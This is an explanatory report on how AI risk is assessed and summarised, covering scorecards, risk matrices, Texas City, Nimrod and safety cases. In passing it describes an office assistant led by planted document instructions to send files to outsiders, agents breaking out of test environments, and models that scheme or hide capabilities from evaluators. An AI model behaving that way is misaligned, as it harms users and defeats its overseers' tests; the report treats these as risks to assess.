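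*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to a set of cyberattacks. According to Jackson and colleagues, it finds that AI increases risk across the attack types it covers, sometimes by making attackers more capable and sometimes by letting them attack more often. These results come from the models, so they can't confirm that the models are accurate.

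There is less evidence for the maximum rule. Specialists reviewed the framework by Wisakanto and colleagues, and its workbook was an early version in initial user testing. Such feedback can show whether assessors find the method clear and useful, but not whether its risk levels match real outcomes. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be perfectly reproducible and that rare events are especially hard to validate.

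Researchers can still test parts of a model. They could run an uplift study on one step of an attack and compare the result with the experts' estimate. They can also change an uncertain input to see whether it affects the decision. Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different assumptions. If the same safeguard ranks as the most effective in all of them, a developer has some reason to choose it, even if the estimates of total damage differ. But the rankings might match only because all the models omit the same connection.

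### A nuclear rule for small increases

US nuclear regulation includes a rule for accepting small increases in risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, applies when a power plant's operator wants to change the conditions of its licence. The operator uses a risk model of the plant to estimate how much the change would increase the frequency of reactor core damage.

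| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor per year | Usual treatment of the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | The regulator considers it, generally without requiring a calculation of the plant's total |
| Between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 | The regulator considers it if the plant's total is reasonably shown to be below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | The regulator does not normally consider it |

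The guide's limits for large, early releases of radioactive material are ten times stricter. A change that meets the numerical limits must also preserve safety margins and several layers of protection to be approved. These requirements give the public some protection if the risk model is wrong.

The guide also calls for operators to track the cumulative effect of their changes. Otherwise, an operator could make twelve changes that each add 0.9 in a million to the yearly risk. Each would fall in the lowest category, but together they would add 10.8 in a million, more than the regulator would normally consider in a single request. AI developers could make the same mistake if they compared each update only with the version before it. They would see a small increase in risk each time and miss the total increase since the version they originally approved.

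Adding up the increases can still understate the total when changes affect safeguards that back each other up. Suppose a plant is in danger only if two pumps fail together, and each independently fails 1% of the time. The chance of both failing is 0.01%. If the operator reduces maintenance on one pump and its failure rate rises to 10%, the combined risk rises to 0.1%, an increase of 0.09 percentage points. A separate assessment of the same change to the other pump gives the same increase, so the two changes appear to add 0.18 points. But if the operator makes both changes, the combined risk rises to 1%, an increase of 0.99 points. An up-to-date model of the whole plant would show the full increase, whereas a running total of separate assessments would miss most of it.

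This rule depends on a good risk model. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has one guide for making decisions with probabilistic risk assessment and another for determining whether a plant's assessment is acceptable for that purpose. AI developers have no widely accepted equivalent. Jackson and colleagues report no agreement on which type of model suits which AI risk, or on how to validate one.

### Why AI lacks the failure data

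Nuclear engineers haven't observed enough core damage accidents to measure a rate of one in a million directly. As a rough rule, showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. The world's reactors have run for far fewer than three million years combined. So engineers instead estimate how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail, then use fault trees to work out how those failures could combine.

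This approach is hard to apply to AI because a neural network doesn't divide neatly into parts with known failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues contrast AI with a power grid, where engineers can list the generators, transformers and breakers and see how they connect. A language model's behaviour can also change after further training or a new release, so last year's failure rate may not apply to this year's version. Agents can find routes to a goal that their designers never considered, and any earlier fault tree would omit those routes.

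A developer with millions of daily users can measure how often its assistant refuses a harmless question or skips a confirmation. It has far less evidence about rare combinations of failures, and the available counts are hard to interpret. For example, the six break-ins in Anthropic's July 2026 review amount to about one in 23,500 test runs. But all six depended on internet access that people had left open by mistake, so the figure can't serve as a general failure rate for AI agents.

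Records are poorer outside the laboratory. Jackson and colleagues note that incident reports often omit which AI capabilities played a part, and that databases of software flaws typically don't record whether AI helped find or exploit them. As AI becomes part of ordinary work, researchers will also find it harder to establish what would have happened without it. The most severe accidents the models cover have not occurred, and near misses are poorly documented.

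Analysts can use wide bands instead of precise probabilities, as Wisakanto and colleagues do. This avoids false precision, but it makes a rule like Regulatory Guide 1.174 hard to apply. If an estimate is uncertain by a factor of ten, an assessor can't tell whether a change adds one in a million to the risk or one in 100,000, and the guide treats those cases differently. An AI developer could still record every small increase in risk it accepted and the safeguards each one relied on. It could then see when two changes had weakened the same safeguard, even without a reliable figure for the total risk.

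## What scorecards and dashboards leave out

A manager who approves a release may see a *scorecard* or *dashboard* instead of a fault tree or a full list of findings. A scorecard is a table or chart that shows risk as a few scores, levels or colours, and a dashboard is a scorecard that updates as new results arrive. Either can make thousands of test results readable in a minute, but it can also hide a chain of findings, even if staff entered every result correctly.

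### From findings to a colour

Suppose the company testing the office assistant summarises its results under security, privacy and reliability.

| Step | What the staff do | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Choose categories | They file each finding under one of the three headings | Findings that fit no heading, and links between findings under different headings |
| Score each category | The assistant passes 97 of 100 security tests | How bad the three failures were, and how far chance affected the score |
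| Set cut-offs | They count 95% or more as green | How close the score is to the cut-off |
| Show a colour | They mark security green | The score itself, and what the tests covered |

The choice of categories does the most to hide a chain of findings. The assistant's tendency to obey instructions in documents is a security finding, while its tendency to send files without confirmation could go under reliability. The shared folder that outsiders can write to may not appear at all, because the IT department runs it. Each category can have its own tests, team and good score, but none covers an attack that combines all three findings.

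Gaps in the testing are also hard to see. If the testers wrote all 100 security tests in English, a score of 97% doesn't show that they left out other languages. A careful designer can mark a whole category "not tested", but that label doesn't reveal gaps within a tested category.

The score also looks more exact than it is. Even if the 100 tests were a random sample of real use, which they rarely are, the true pass rate could plausibly be from about 91% to 99%. The 95% cut-off falls inside that range, so the assistant may be rated green by luck. The score also doesn't show whether the three failures were clumsy sentences or leaked files. Scores of 95% and 100% get the same colour, while 94% and 95% get different ones. If the company then merges the three colours into one by taking an average or a maximum, it loses even more information.

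### Cox's case against risk matrices

The risk matrix, often drawn as a coloured grid, has attracted more criticism than any other kind of scorecard. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, a 2008 article by the risk analyst Tony Cox, started much of that criticism. Cox examined the mathematics of the grid, leaving aside whether people fill it in well.

A small matrix is enough to show the problems. Suppose a company rates likelihood as high at 50% or more and damage as high at $5 million or more. It colours a risk green if neither is high, yellow if one is, and red if both are.

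*Range compression* means that very different risks get the same rating. A 1% chance of losing $100,000 is an expected loss of $1,000, and a 45% chance of losing $4.5 million is an expected loss of about $2 million. Both are rated green, although the second expected loss is about two thousand times the first.

A risk matrix can also rank two risks in the wrong order. A 60% chance of losing $500,000 is rated yellow because the likelihood is high, but the expected loss is only $300,000. A green risk with an expected loss of $2 million is almost seven times as large, yet a team that starts with the yellow risks will address it later.

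Cox found that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, sometimes less than 10%. Two risks in the same cell get the same rating, and the right order for many pairs in different cells depends on where each risk lies within its cell. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that works through Cox's proof, notes that the basic argument assumes likelihood and impact are independent and evenly spread. If they are negatively correlated, so that more damaging risks tend to be less likely, the matrix does worse and can be less accurate than a random ranking.

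The same small matrix can produce this result. Suppose the company has seven risks, and likelihood falls by ten percentage points for each extra $1 million of damage.

| Damage | Likelihood | Expected loss | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 65% | $0.65 million | Yellow |
| $2 million | 55% | $1.10 million | Yellow |
| $3 million | 45% | $1.35 million | Green |
| $4 million | 35% | $1.40 million | Green |
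| $5 million | 25% | $1.25 million | Yellow |
| $6 million | 15% | $0.90 million | Yellow |
| $7 million | 5% | $0.35 million | Yellow |

The two green risks have the largest expected losses in the table. The table contains ten pairs of one green and one yellow risk, and the matrix puts all ten in the wrong order, while random guessing would get about five right.

The numbers are chosen to make the problem as bad as possible, and a matrix with more bands would make fewer errors. If the more damaging risks were also the more likely ones, even this crude grid would rank them well. But severity and likelihood are commonly negatively correlated, since small faults are usually more common than disasters. AI test findings could easily follow that pattern, with many frequent, mild failures and a few rare, serious ones.

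A company can reasonably rank risks by something other than expected loss. If losing $7 million would bankrupt it, it may sensibly worry about that risk most, even at a 5% chance. The matrix doesn't help it much, because that risk and a 65% chance of losing $1 million are both yellow.

People still recommend matrices despite these flaws. A review in JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, narrowed 527 papers to 30 that promoted the matrix as a best practice and demonstrated one. One flaw the review covers is inconsistent limits on acceptable risk, where a red cell can stand for less risk than a yellow one. Another is centering bias, people's tendency to avoid the ends of a scale, which crowds risks into the middle and adds to range compression.

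### The defence of matrices

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), a critical survey, lists the reasons risk matrices are popular. They are simple, most people understand traffic-light colours, organisations have used them for decades, and a team can fill one in with little or no data. The last reason matters for AI, because a developer's staff may still be able to agree that a new kind of misuse is "unlikely" when they can't estimate its probability.

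Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, defends risk matrices because they present complex information concisely and, with a good facilitator, produce timely results in a workshop. On this view, much of their value comes from the discussion they prompt. When an engineer rates a risk "likely" and a lawyer rates it "rare", they have to explain themselves, and one of them may turn out to know about a weakness the other doesn't. Talbot accepts that users who are inexperienced, biased or have an agenda can produce misleading ratings.

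In a reply to Cox, Julian Talbot agrees with most of the findings but objects to their scope. He argues that studying a poorly defined matrix without the information people put into it reveals little about results in practice, just as a laboratory test of a drug's lethal dose doesn't reflect how patients use the drug. This is a fair objection to Cox's even spread of risks, which no real organisation has. But a matrix can perform worse on real risks as well as better, as the negative correlation shows.

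The defence is also strongest for the people who attended the discussion. They heard the engineer and the lawyer argue, and they know which ratings were guesses. An executive who receives only the finished grid a week later has none of that context, so the notes of the discussion may be more useful than the grid for a release decision.

Other specialists are trying to repair the method. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) responds to the growing use of matrices in decisions about public warnings. Taggart and Wilke, who work at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, acknowledge that matrices can lead to perverse warnings and that forecasters have lacked objective ways to evaluate the results. They propose a framework that addresses both problems. Forecasters issue many warnings and soon see what weather follows, which gives them a record that AI developers don't have for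 catastrophes.

### The injury rate at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured another 180. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigated and wrote the *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report*. At the board's urging, BP also set up an independent panel, chaired by former US Secretary of State James Baker, to review its safety culture and oversight. Both official investigations concluded that BP had relied on a safety figure that measured something else.

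Before the explosion, the refinery's recordable injury rate, the number of injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers per year, was one-third of the industry average. In July 2004, the site reported a "best ever" rate to the head of BP's refining and marketing business. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the refinery's top manager told supervisors that safety performance so far that year might be the best ever.

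The rate mostly reflects *personal safety*, which concerns accidents such as slips, falls and vehicle collisions. *Process safety* concerns fires, explosions and chemical releases. These are much rarer, so a refinery can go for years without one while its equipment decays. In 2004, three major accidents killed three workers at Texas City, but BP's version of the rate counted a death the same as any other recordable injury.

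BP had other figures that pointed the opposite way, as CSB found.

| Process safety measure at Texas City | Result |
|---|---|
| Incidents in which material escaped from equipment | Up from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004 |
| Required process safety actions completed | Down from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, against a target of 90% |
| Actions completed after process safety investigations | 33% by the end of 2004 |
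| Availability of equipment, compared with other US refineries | 79th of 82 in 2004 |

None of these measures affected the site's bonuses. For 2003 and 2004, the only safety measure in the bonus scheme was the injury rate. Safety counted for 10% of the bonus and "cost leadership" for 50%.

According to BP's vice president for health, safety and environment in refining, executives considered intervening further at Texas City but decided against it because injury rates had improved. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, likewise concentrated on sites with high injury rates. Between 1995 and the explosion, its federal inspectors carried out no planned comprehensive process safety inspections at oil refineries.

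Information also disappeared as it moved up through BP. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that the company combined data from its refineries at each level of reporting until figures for individual refineries no longer appeared. A 2004 report to BP's chief executive described "real advancements" in safety across the refining and marketing business but left out the year's three major accidents and three deaths at Texas City.

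A list of risks can omit a hazard because of how it was categorised, a problem similar to the office assistant's. In 2003, the refinery's list of its top 80 major accident risks omitted the blowdown drums, vessels that received liquid and vapour when pressure in the equipment rose too high. A separate environmental assessment had ranked releases involving the same drums second among its concerns. The refinery had recognised the drums as a source of pollution but did not give them the same attention as a danger to workers.

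Several failures contributed to the explosion. Operators restarting a unit pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The level indicator showed a falling level while the tower overfilled, and a separate high-level alarm did not sound. Liquid then poured out of a blowdown stack that had no flare to burn it off, and an idling truck probably ignited the vapour. All the deaths occurred in or near work trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet (37 metres) from the blowdown drum.

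Several of these conditions had appeared before. Staff had already reported that the level indicator was faulty, and the stack had released flammable material eight times in earlier years. BP recorded five of those releases as environmental events, left three out of its databases, and investigated only two as safety incidents. In the five years before the disaster, more than three-quarters of the tower's startups had exceeded the range of the level instrument, and nobody reported this as a problem. A manager could not have learned any of this from the injury rate.

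A better scorecard might not have prevented the explosion, because managers already had plenty of warnings in plain words. Consultants reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" at the site in January 2005, and the refinery's own 2005 safety plan warned that the refinery was likely to kill someone within 12 to 18 months. CSB also blames cost-cutting, production pressure and weak oversight by the board. The injury rate was one of several causes, because it gave executives a reason to believe that things were improving, which the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel calls a "false sense of confidence".

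### OpenAI's Preparedness scorecard

In December 2023, OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking catastrophic risks from its models. Its scorecard had four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Each could be rated low, medium, high or critical. Testers were to score every category before and after safeguards, which OpenAI called *mitigations*, were applied.

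OpenAI could deploy a model only if its score after mitigations was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was high or below. A high score in a single category was enough to block deployment, so good results elsewhere could not offset it as they could in an average.

The rule did not account for combinations, so three medium scores counted for no more than one. Suppose a model scored medium in three categories. By OpenAI's definitions, it could make attackers at least twice as fast at key hacking tasks, write as persuasively as a typical person, and carry out varied chains of actions and acquire resources. A criminal could use the three abilities together to run a large campaign of personalised scams and break-ins.

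OpenAI knew about this limit and wrote in the framework that the categories are "likely to interact with each other." The framework explains that OpenAI grouped the risks partly for operational efficiency and to keep the list short. It also calls the thresholds speculative and includes a process for finding new kinds of risk. The deployment rule set a minimum standard, and the company's Safety Advisory Group could recommend further steps for a model that met it. The scorecard had no place for a dangerous combination of risks, so whether one came up would have depended on the group's discussion.

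In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the scorecard with two kinds of document, described in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The Capabilities Report, as the scorecard is now called, assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold. The Safeguards Report explains how OpenAI designed the protections and checked that they work.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked categories | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
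| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, critical |
| Condition for deployment | No category above medium after mitigations | For a model with high capability, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |

OpenAI said it made the update partly because it expects safety to depend increasingly on real-world safeguards as models become more capable. It also wanted a sharper focus on particular risks, stronger requirements for reducing them, and clearer guidance on how it evaluates, governs and discloses its safeguards. It did not cite interactions between categories as a reason, so the update isn't evidence that OpenAI found a dangerous combination that its scores didn't show.

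The change does help readers tell whether a low rating depends on safeguards. The 2023 scorecard partly showed this by including the score before mitigations, but a report devoted to safeguards can also explain which ones matter and why.

The new categories still exclude some risks. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and instantaneous or irremediable. These criteria are sensible for choosing what to monitor most closely, but a harm that builds up slowly over many conversations could fail the last one, and a dangerous combination that nobody knows how to test might not count as measurable. OpenAI now handles persuasion outside the framework, through rules for model behaviour, limits on political uses and investigations of misuse, so reviewers have to look beyond the framework's reports to see how persuasion might add to a cybersecurity risk.

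### What safety benchmarks count

Many scores on AI scorecards come from *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tests for comparing models. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that most are poorly suited to measuring risk.

| Feature | Benchmarks, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Test only known risks with known triggers | 170 (81%) |
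| Search for unforeseen behaviour | 2 (1%) |
| Rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates | 166 (79%) |
| Distinguish levels of severity | 36 (17%) |
| Give a principled basis for those levels | 14 (7%) |
| Test only single, isolated exchanges | 143 (68%) |

The last row matters most for harm that builds up over a conversation. One of the two benchmarks that test for unforeseen behaviour lets several models interact, which can reveal effects such as herding, where models copy one another.

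Most of the benchmarks also omit severity, and developers' published failure rates usually do too. Some benchmarks use graded scales, but they often don't explain whether the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. Yu and colleagues add that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm to users.

Readers can infer little about risk from a failure rate unless they know how often people send harmful requests. Suppose two products each fail on 2% of harmful requests. If one request in 1,000 is harmful on the first product and one in 10,000 on the second, the first will produce 20 failures per million requests and the second will produce two. In their illustration, Yu and colleagues also found that systems with similar scores could differ about tenfold in the risk they pose in use.

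The AIR 2024 benchmark, used as a case study, is better than most. It draws its categories from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies, and the most comprehensive of three earlier benchmarks covers only 71% of its detailed risk categories. But it reports results such as an 89% refusal rate without a margin of error, and it tests models in single exchanges. Even a benchmark that covers many separate risks can therefore miss how they combine.

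Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations:

- **Coverage:** document blind spots, search for new failures, and treat known machine learning problems, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data, as safety concerns.
- **Risk:** call a failure rate an observed rate rather than a probability and relate it to real use, justify severity levels, and account for uncertainty, for example with safety margins.
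- **Measurement:** define what "safety" means in each test, record exact versions, draw on real use, and keep revising the tests with help from the people affected.

The counts depend on how the researchers classified each benchmark and give an obscure benchmark the same weight as a popular one. Developers also use private tests and red-teaming, so the review doesn't cover everything behind a release decision. The recommendations are reasonable, but Yu and colleagues illustrate them with a case study and rough estimates rather than testing whether they improve decisions. Some also conflict with what makes benchmarks useful, since results are harder to compare across years when the test constantly changes.

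### What must accompany a scorecard

Scorecards are still useful. A developer that runs the same tests on every version can quickly see when a model has become worse at refusing dangerous requests. A table of results takes minutes to read, which matters when a company releases models every few weeks. When a company publishes both its scores and its deployment rule, as OpenAI has done for models including GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5, outsiders can check whether the scores meet the rule.

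Scorecards also influence what people work on. The Texas City process safety manager noted that the completion rate for process safety actions had fallen since BP removed it from the bonus formula in 2003. That is one manager's account, but it suggests that adding a neglected measure to the scorecard can improve it, if the measure matters to the people responsible for it.

The BP panel recommended combining *lagging indicators*, which count past failures such as leaks, with *leading indicators*, which track preventive work such as inspections finished on time. An AI developer could likewise report both how many harmful requests got past its safeguards and how many known weaknesses were overdue for repair. The developer can use the second number to spot problems before anyone is harmed.

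Readers also need to know, at a minimum, the version of the system, the number of tests, the margin of error, the worst individual results, and the areas that nobody tested. The scorecard should name any safeguard that a score depends on.

None of this will reveal a chain unless reviewers can still see the individual findings and their preconditions. For the office assistant, a reviewer would need to be able to open the green security score, see that the assistant obeys instructions in documents, and then find the separate entries for the shared folder and the unconfirmed emails. Someone also needs to be responsible for reading across the categories, because the security and reliability teams may each have good reason to think their own part is fine.

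## How a safety case argues from many findings to one conclusion

The UK Ministry of Defence defines a *safety case* as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Whoever writes one has to state why the results, taken together, should make the system acceptable. A scorecard shows results under separate headings without giving that reason.

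UK law has required safety cases at nuclear sites since 1965. It extended the requirement to offshore oil and gas after fires destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in 1988 and killed 167 people. The reasoning, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, is that the organisation running a system understands it best and so should find the hazards (potential sources of harm) and show how it controls them, instead of only following a regulator's rules. Google DeepMind and Anthropic now refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks.

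### Claims, context and evidence

A *claim* is a statement the authors want readers to accept. *Evidence* is the data or records supporting it, and the *argument* explains why the evidence is good enough. In the manual's example, the main claim is that an aircrew are competent for a task. Three smaller claims support it: the crew have qualified, they have flown recently enough, and someone regularly assesses them. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence, such as course reports.

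In this example, flying logbooks are evidence both that the instructors are qualified and that the crew fly often enough. The example therefore also includes evidence that supervisors check the logbooks every month. If the checks stopped, both claims would lose support at once, much as a shared cause can make several safeguards fail.

*Context* sets the limits of a claim. For an AI system, it includes the model's version, its tools and the people who can use it. When one of these changes, staff can check which claims in the argument still hold.

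Many authors draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in this notation. The table shows the notation's main elements, with examples for the office assistant.

| Element | Shape | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | The assistant does not send company files to outsiders |
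| Strategy (how the authors divide up a goal) | Parallelogram | Consider each hazard in turn |
| Solution (a reference to evidence) | Circle | Results of the email tests |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | Staff use version 2, which can read a shared folder and send email |
| Assumption | Oval | Only the owner gives the assistant instructions |
| Undeveloped goal | Diamond under the goal | A claim that the authors have not yet supported |

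The "low" rating for the unconfirmed emails left out the assumption in the table. A GSN diagram shows this assumption in its own oval, so anyone who knows that the assistant also obeys instructions in documents can see that the assumption is false.

Arrows connect each goal to the goals and evidence offered below it as support, but they don't show that the support is sufficient. Tim Kelly, whose doctoral thesis at the University of York is a standard source on GSN, warns that complex, colourful diagrams can make authors and readers overconfident. The manual's example diagram was drawn in PowerPoint, and the Military Aviation Authority considers the knowledge of the people building the argument more important than the software.

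### Reasons to doubt an argument

A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference. Suppose the authors cite 100 successful email tests as evidence for their claim that the office assistant does not send files to outsiders.

| What the defeater calls into question | Example |
|---|---|
| The claim | A tester got the assistant to send a file to an outside address |
| The evidence | The testers used an older version of the assistant |
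| The inference from the evidence to the claim | In every test the instructions came from the owner, so the tests reveal nothing about instructions in documents |

Authors can respond to a defeater by finding new evidence, narrowing the claim or repairing the system. They can also leave it unresolved and tell the decision-maker. Assurance 2.0, a method developed by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, requires its users to look for defeaters until no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion.

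A minor finding can be an important defeater. Outsiders' access to the shared folder does little harm by itself, but it defeats the assumption that only trusted staff write the documents. How much a finding weakens the argument therefore depends on which claims depend on the problem not existing.

### A frontier AI example from top to bottom

Feakins and colleagues illustrate the method with a four-level GSN diagram for an unnamed frontier AI system (one of the most capable general-purpose models).

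| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Top goal | The system does not lead to catastrophic impact |
| Hazardous events | Deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims; and CBRN capabilities, which could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Controls for each event | Measures during development, at deployment and after deployment |
| Evidence | References to data or results in published research |

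The discussion of CBRN capabilities shows how one branch works. A model learns about dangerous topics from its training data, which is too large for developers to remove every trace of them. Developers can therefore use human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. This training is imperfect, so they can add *deliberative alignment*, which teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Some risk remains, and the person responsible for it decides whether to accept it or pay for further work. The research behind the diagram includes studies of filtering training data and of classifiers that block attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

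The branches cover the whole life of the system because Feakins and colleagues think AI developers rely too heavily on tests at the end of development. They contrast this with aviation, where the case that an aircraft is safe to fly rests on engineers' careful decisions throughout its design as well as on successful test flights.

The written walkthrough follows each hazardous event down its own branch, but the branches affect each other in at least three ways. Feakins and colleagues mention that training on human feedback can make a model more sycophantic, so a control for one hazard can increase another that the diagram leaves out. They also cite deliberative alignment as a control for both hazards, including a result in which it reduced the rate of scheming, a form of deception, from over 10% to under 1%. If the method works less well than developers expect, both branches weaken. And a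 deceptively aligned model might hide what it knows about weapons during a test, so the test results in the CBRN branch depend partly on the claim in the other branch.

The example is meant to show how to build an argument, and its evidence comes from separate studies instead of one real system, so these connections don't make it a bad example. But a developer who copied its structure would need to add claims about how the branches interact.

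### What the top claim takes for granted

Suppose the authors show that the risk from every hazard on their list is acceptable. They can conclude that the system is acceptable only if two more premises are true:

- **Completeness:** the list includes every hazard that matters.
- **Interaction:** the hazards do not combine into an unacceptable risk.

The office assistant fails on interaction. All three of its weaknesses are on the list, but together they form a chain.

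The interaction premise can also be false when the hazards are unconnected, because several small risks can each stay within the limit for a single hazard but together exceed the limit for the whole system.

Authors could make the interaction premise part of completeness by listing each dangerous combination as its own hazard. In practice, stating the premise separately helps, because a team that has carefully listed every component and every known failure may think its list is complete without having considered any combinations.

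Nobody can prove that a list of hazards is complete, but a separate team can provide evidence by doing its own search. If the team finds ten hazards and all of them are already on the list, the list is probably fairly complete. If four of the ten are new, others are probably still missing. To support the interaction premise, testers can compare the assumptions behind different claims and test the most worrying combinations on the whole system. How much of this work is reasonable depends on the possible harm, since a developer that had to rule out every combination could never release anything.

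The usual UK standard for accepting risks, ALARP, can also mislead a team that applies it to one hazard at a time. It requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so an organisation can stop reducing a risk when the money, time and effort needed would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose it would take a month to close the office assistant's shared folder to outsiders. That month looks disproportionate if an outsider can only leave a harmless document there, but worthwhile if the folder is one step in the theft of the company's files.

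### Whether published sources state the premises

Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that their two hazardous events are "two of many", so their example doesn't support its own top goal, which covers catastrophic impact of any kind. That is acceptable in an illustration, but a real safety case would need to support its top goal. The written walkthrough also has no claim about interaction.

Feakins and colleagues also explain why it is difficult to list every hazard of frontier AI. Researchers have not agreed on which hazards to include, and some count only harms that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A training fault that causes small harms in many products might then never appear on the list, even if it could contribute to a larger harm.

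According to the Ministry of Defence's guidance, one purpose of a safety case is to document that "all identified risks are tolerable" and as low as reasonably practicable. Because this covers only identified risks, an organisation could meet the aim by identifying very few. Kelly describes a related trap, in which authors claim that they have acceptably mitigated all identified hazards and then refer readers to the hazard log, the organisation's record of hazards and how it is dealing with them. The claim may conceal unfinished work in the log.

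The wording of a safety goal can leave out interactions between failures. Ziosi and colleagues give the example "no single failure shall cause loss of life." A system in which any two failures together are fatal could still meet that goal.

Nuclear guidance covers combinations more directly. ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, refers to internal hazards, such as a fire inside a plant, in combination with external ones. It also tells operators to plan for incidents during which further internal hazards develop. Such planning is easier for a nuclear site, where engineers know which rooms a fire could reach, than for a general-purpose AI model.

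### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The inquiry concluded that fuel had probably overflowed through a valve during refuelling, run back along the fuselage, entered a compartment and ignited on a hot-air duct. The valve and the duct were working as their designers intended. Engineers had created the danger in three stages. They fitted the duct in about 1969, added an air-conditioning unit that used it in about 1979, and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. An earlier military inquiry had considered a leaking fuel coupling equally likely, so the most probable explanation, though not a certain one, is that the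 accident happened without any broken part.

The aircraft already had a safety case, which three organisations had worked on between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the inquiry's executive summary, which describes how the three organisations handled the hazards.

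BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot-air duct, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the work and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports. The project team later rated H73 "tolerable", which the inquiry said it plainly was not. According to Army Technology, the team's leader eventually agreed that his team should have graded an explosion in the compartment higher than "improbable".

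The Military Aviation Authority lists several statements in the safety case that did not match the aircraft.

| Statement in the safety case | Actual condition of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment | The compartment had neither |
| The hot-air duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the duct cooler | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places |
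| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | The fleet had about 30 coupling leaks a year in 1988 |

The argument for the aircraft's safety failed at every step. Many of the listed hazards were still open, so they were not all acceptable. The list also omitted the route from the refuelling valve to the compartment, even though RAF staff had already seen fuel escape from the valve during refuelling and knew that fuel running along the outside could get back in through joints further aft. The premise about interactions was false, because fuel from the valve could reach the hot duct. A reviewer who considered the valve alone would see some fuel spilling outside the aircraft, and one who considered the duct alone would see a hot pipe in a compartment that was supposed to be dry.

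Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that the aircraft would not have been lost if its authors had worked with proper care. The necessary information already existed, so this conclusion is reasonable, though nobody can be sure of it. The inquiry attributed much of the failure to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. It also blamed years of budget cuts and reorganisation, and compared the organisational causes with those at BP's Texas City refinery. BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in its own procedures in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*.

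Crews and engineers could have corrected some of the errors immediately. But nobody at the Nimrod's home base had helped write the safety case, and few people there knew it existed. Only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, gave full access to it.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) still calls safety cases "invaluable", provided the organisation responsible writes them itself and keeps them short. His inquiry recommended renaming them "risk cases", so that writers would set out to manage risk instead of assuming safety. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence later rejected the idea.

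Haddon-Cave criticised safety cases for often giving trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, so that readers could not see which mattered. Paying more attention to minor findings could repeat this fault if a safety case gave every pair of them a paragraph. Authors can avoid this by including only the minor findings that weaken an important claim.

### Leveson's objection and the replies

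The engineer Nancy Leveson is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. Leveson (2016), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, compares how regulators decide that a system is safe enough and what evidence they require. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises one of her main objections, that safety cases invite *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence for a conclusion one has already reached. Someone who has to show that a system is safe has little reason to look for a combination of findings that would show that it is not.

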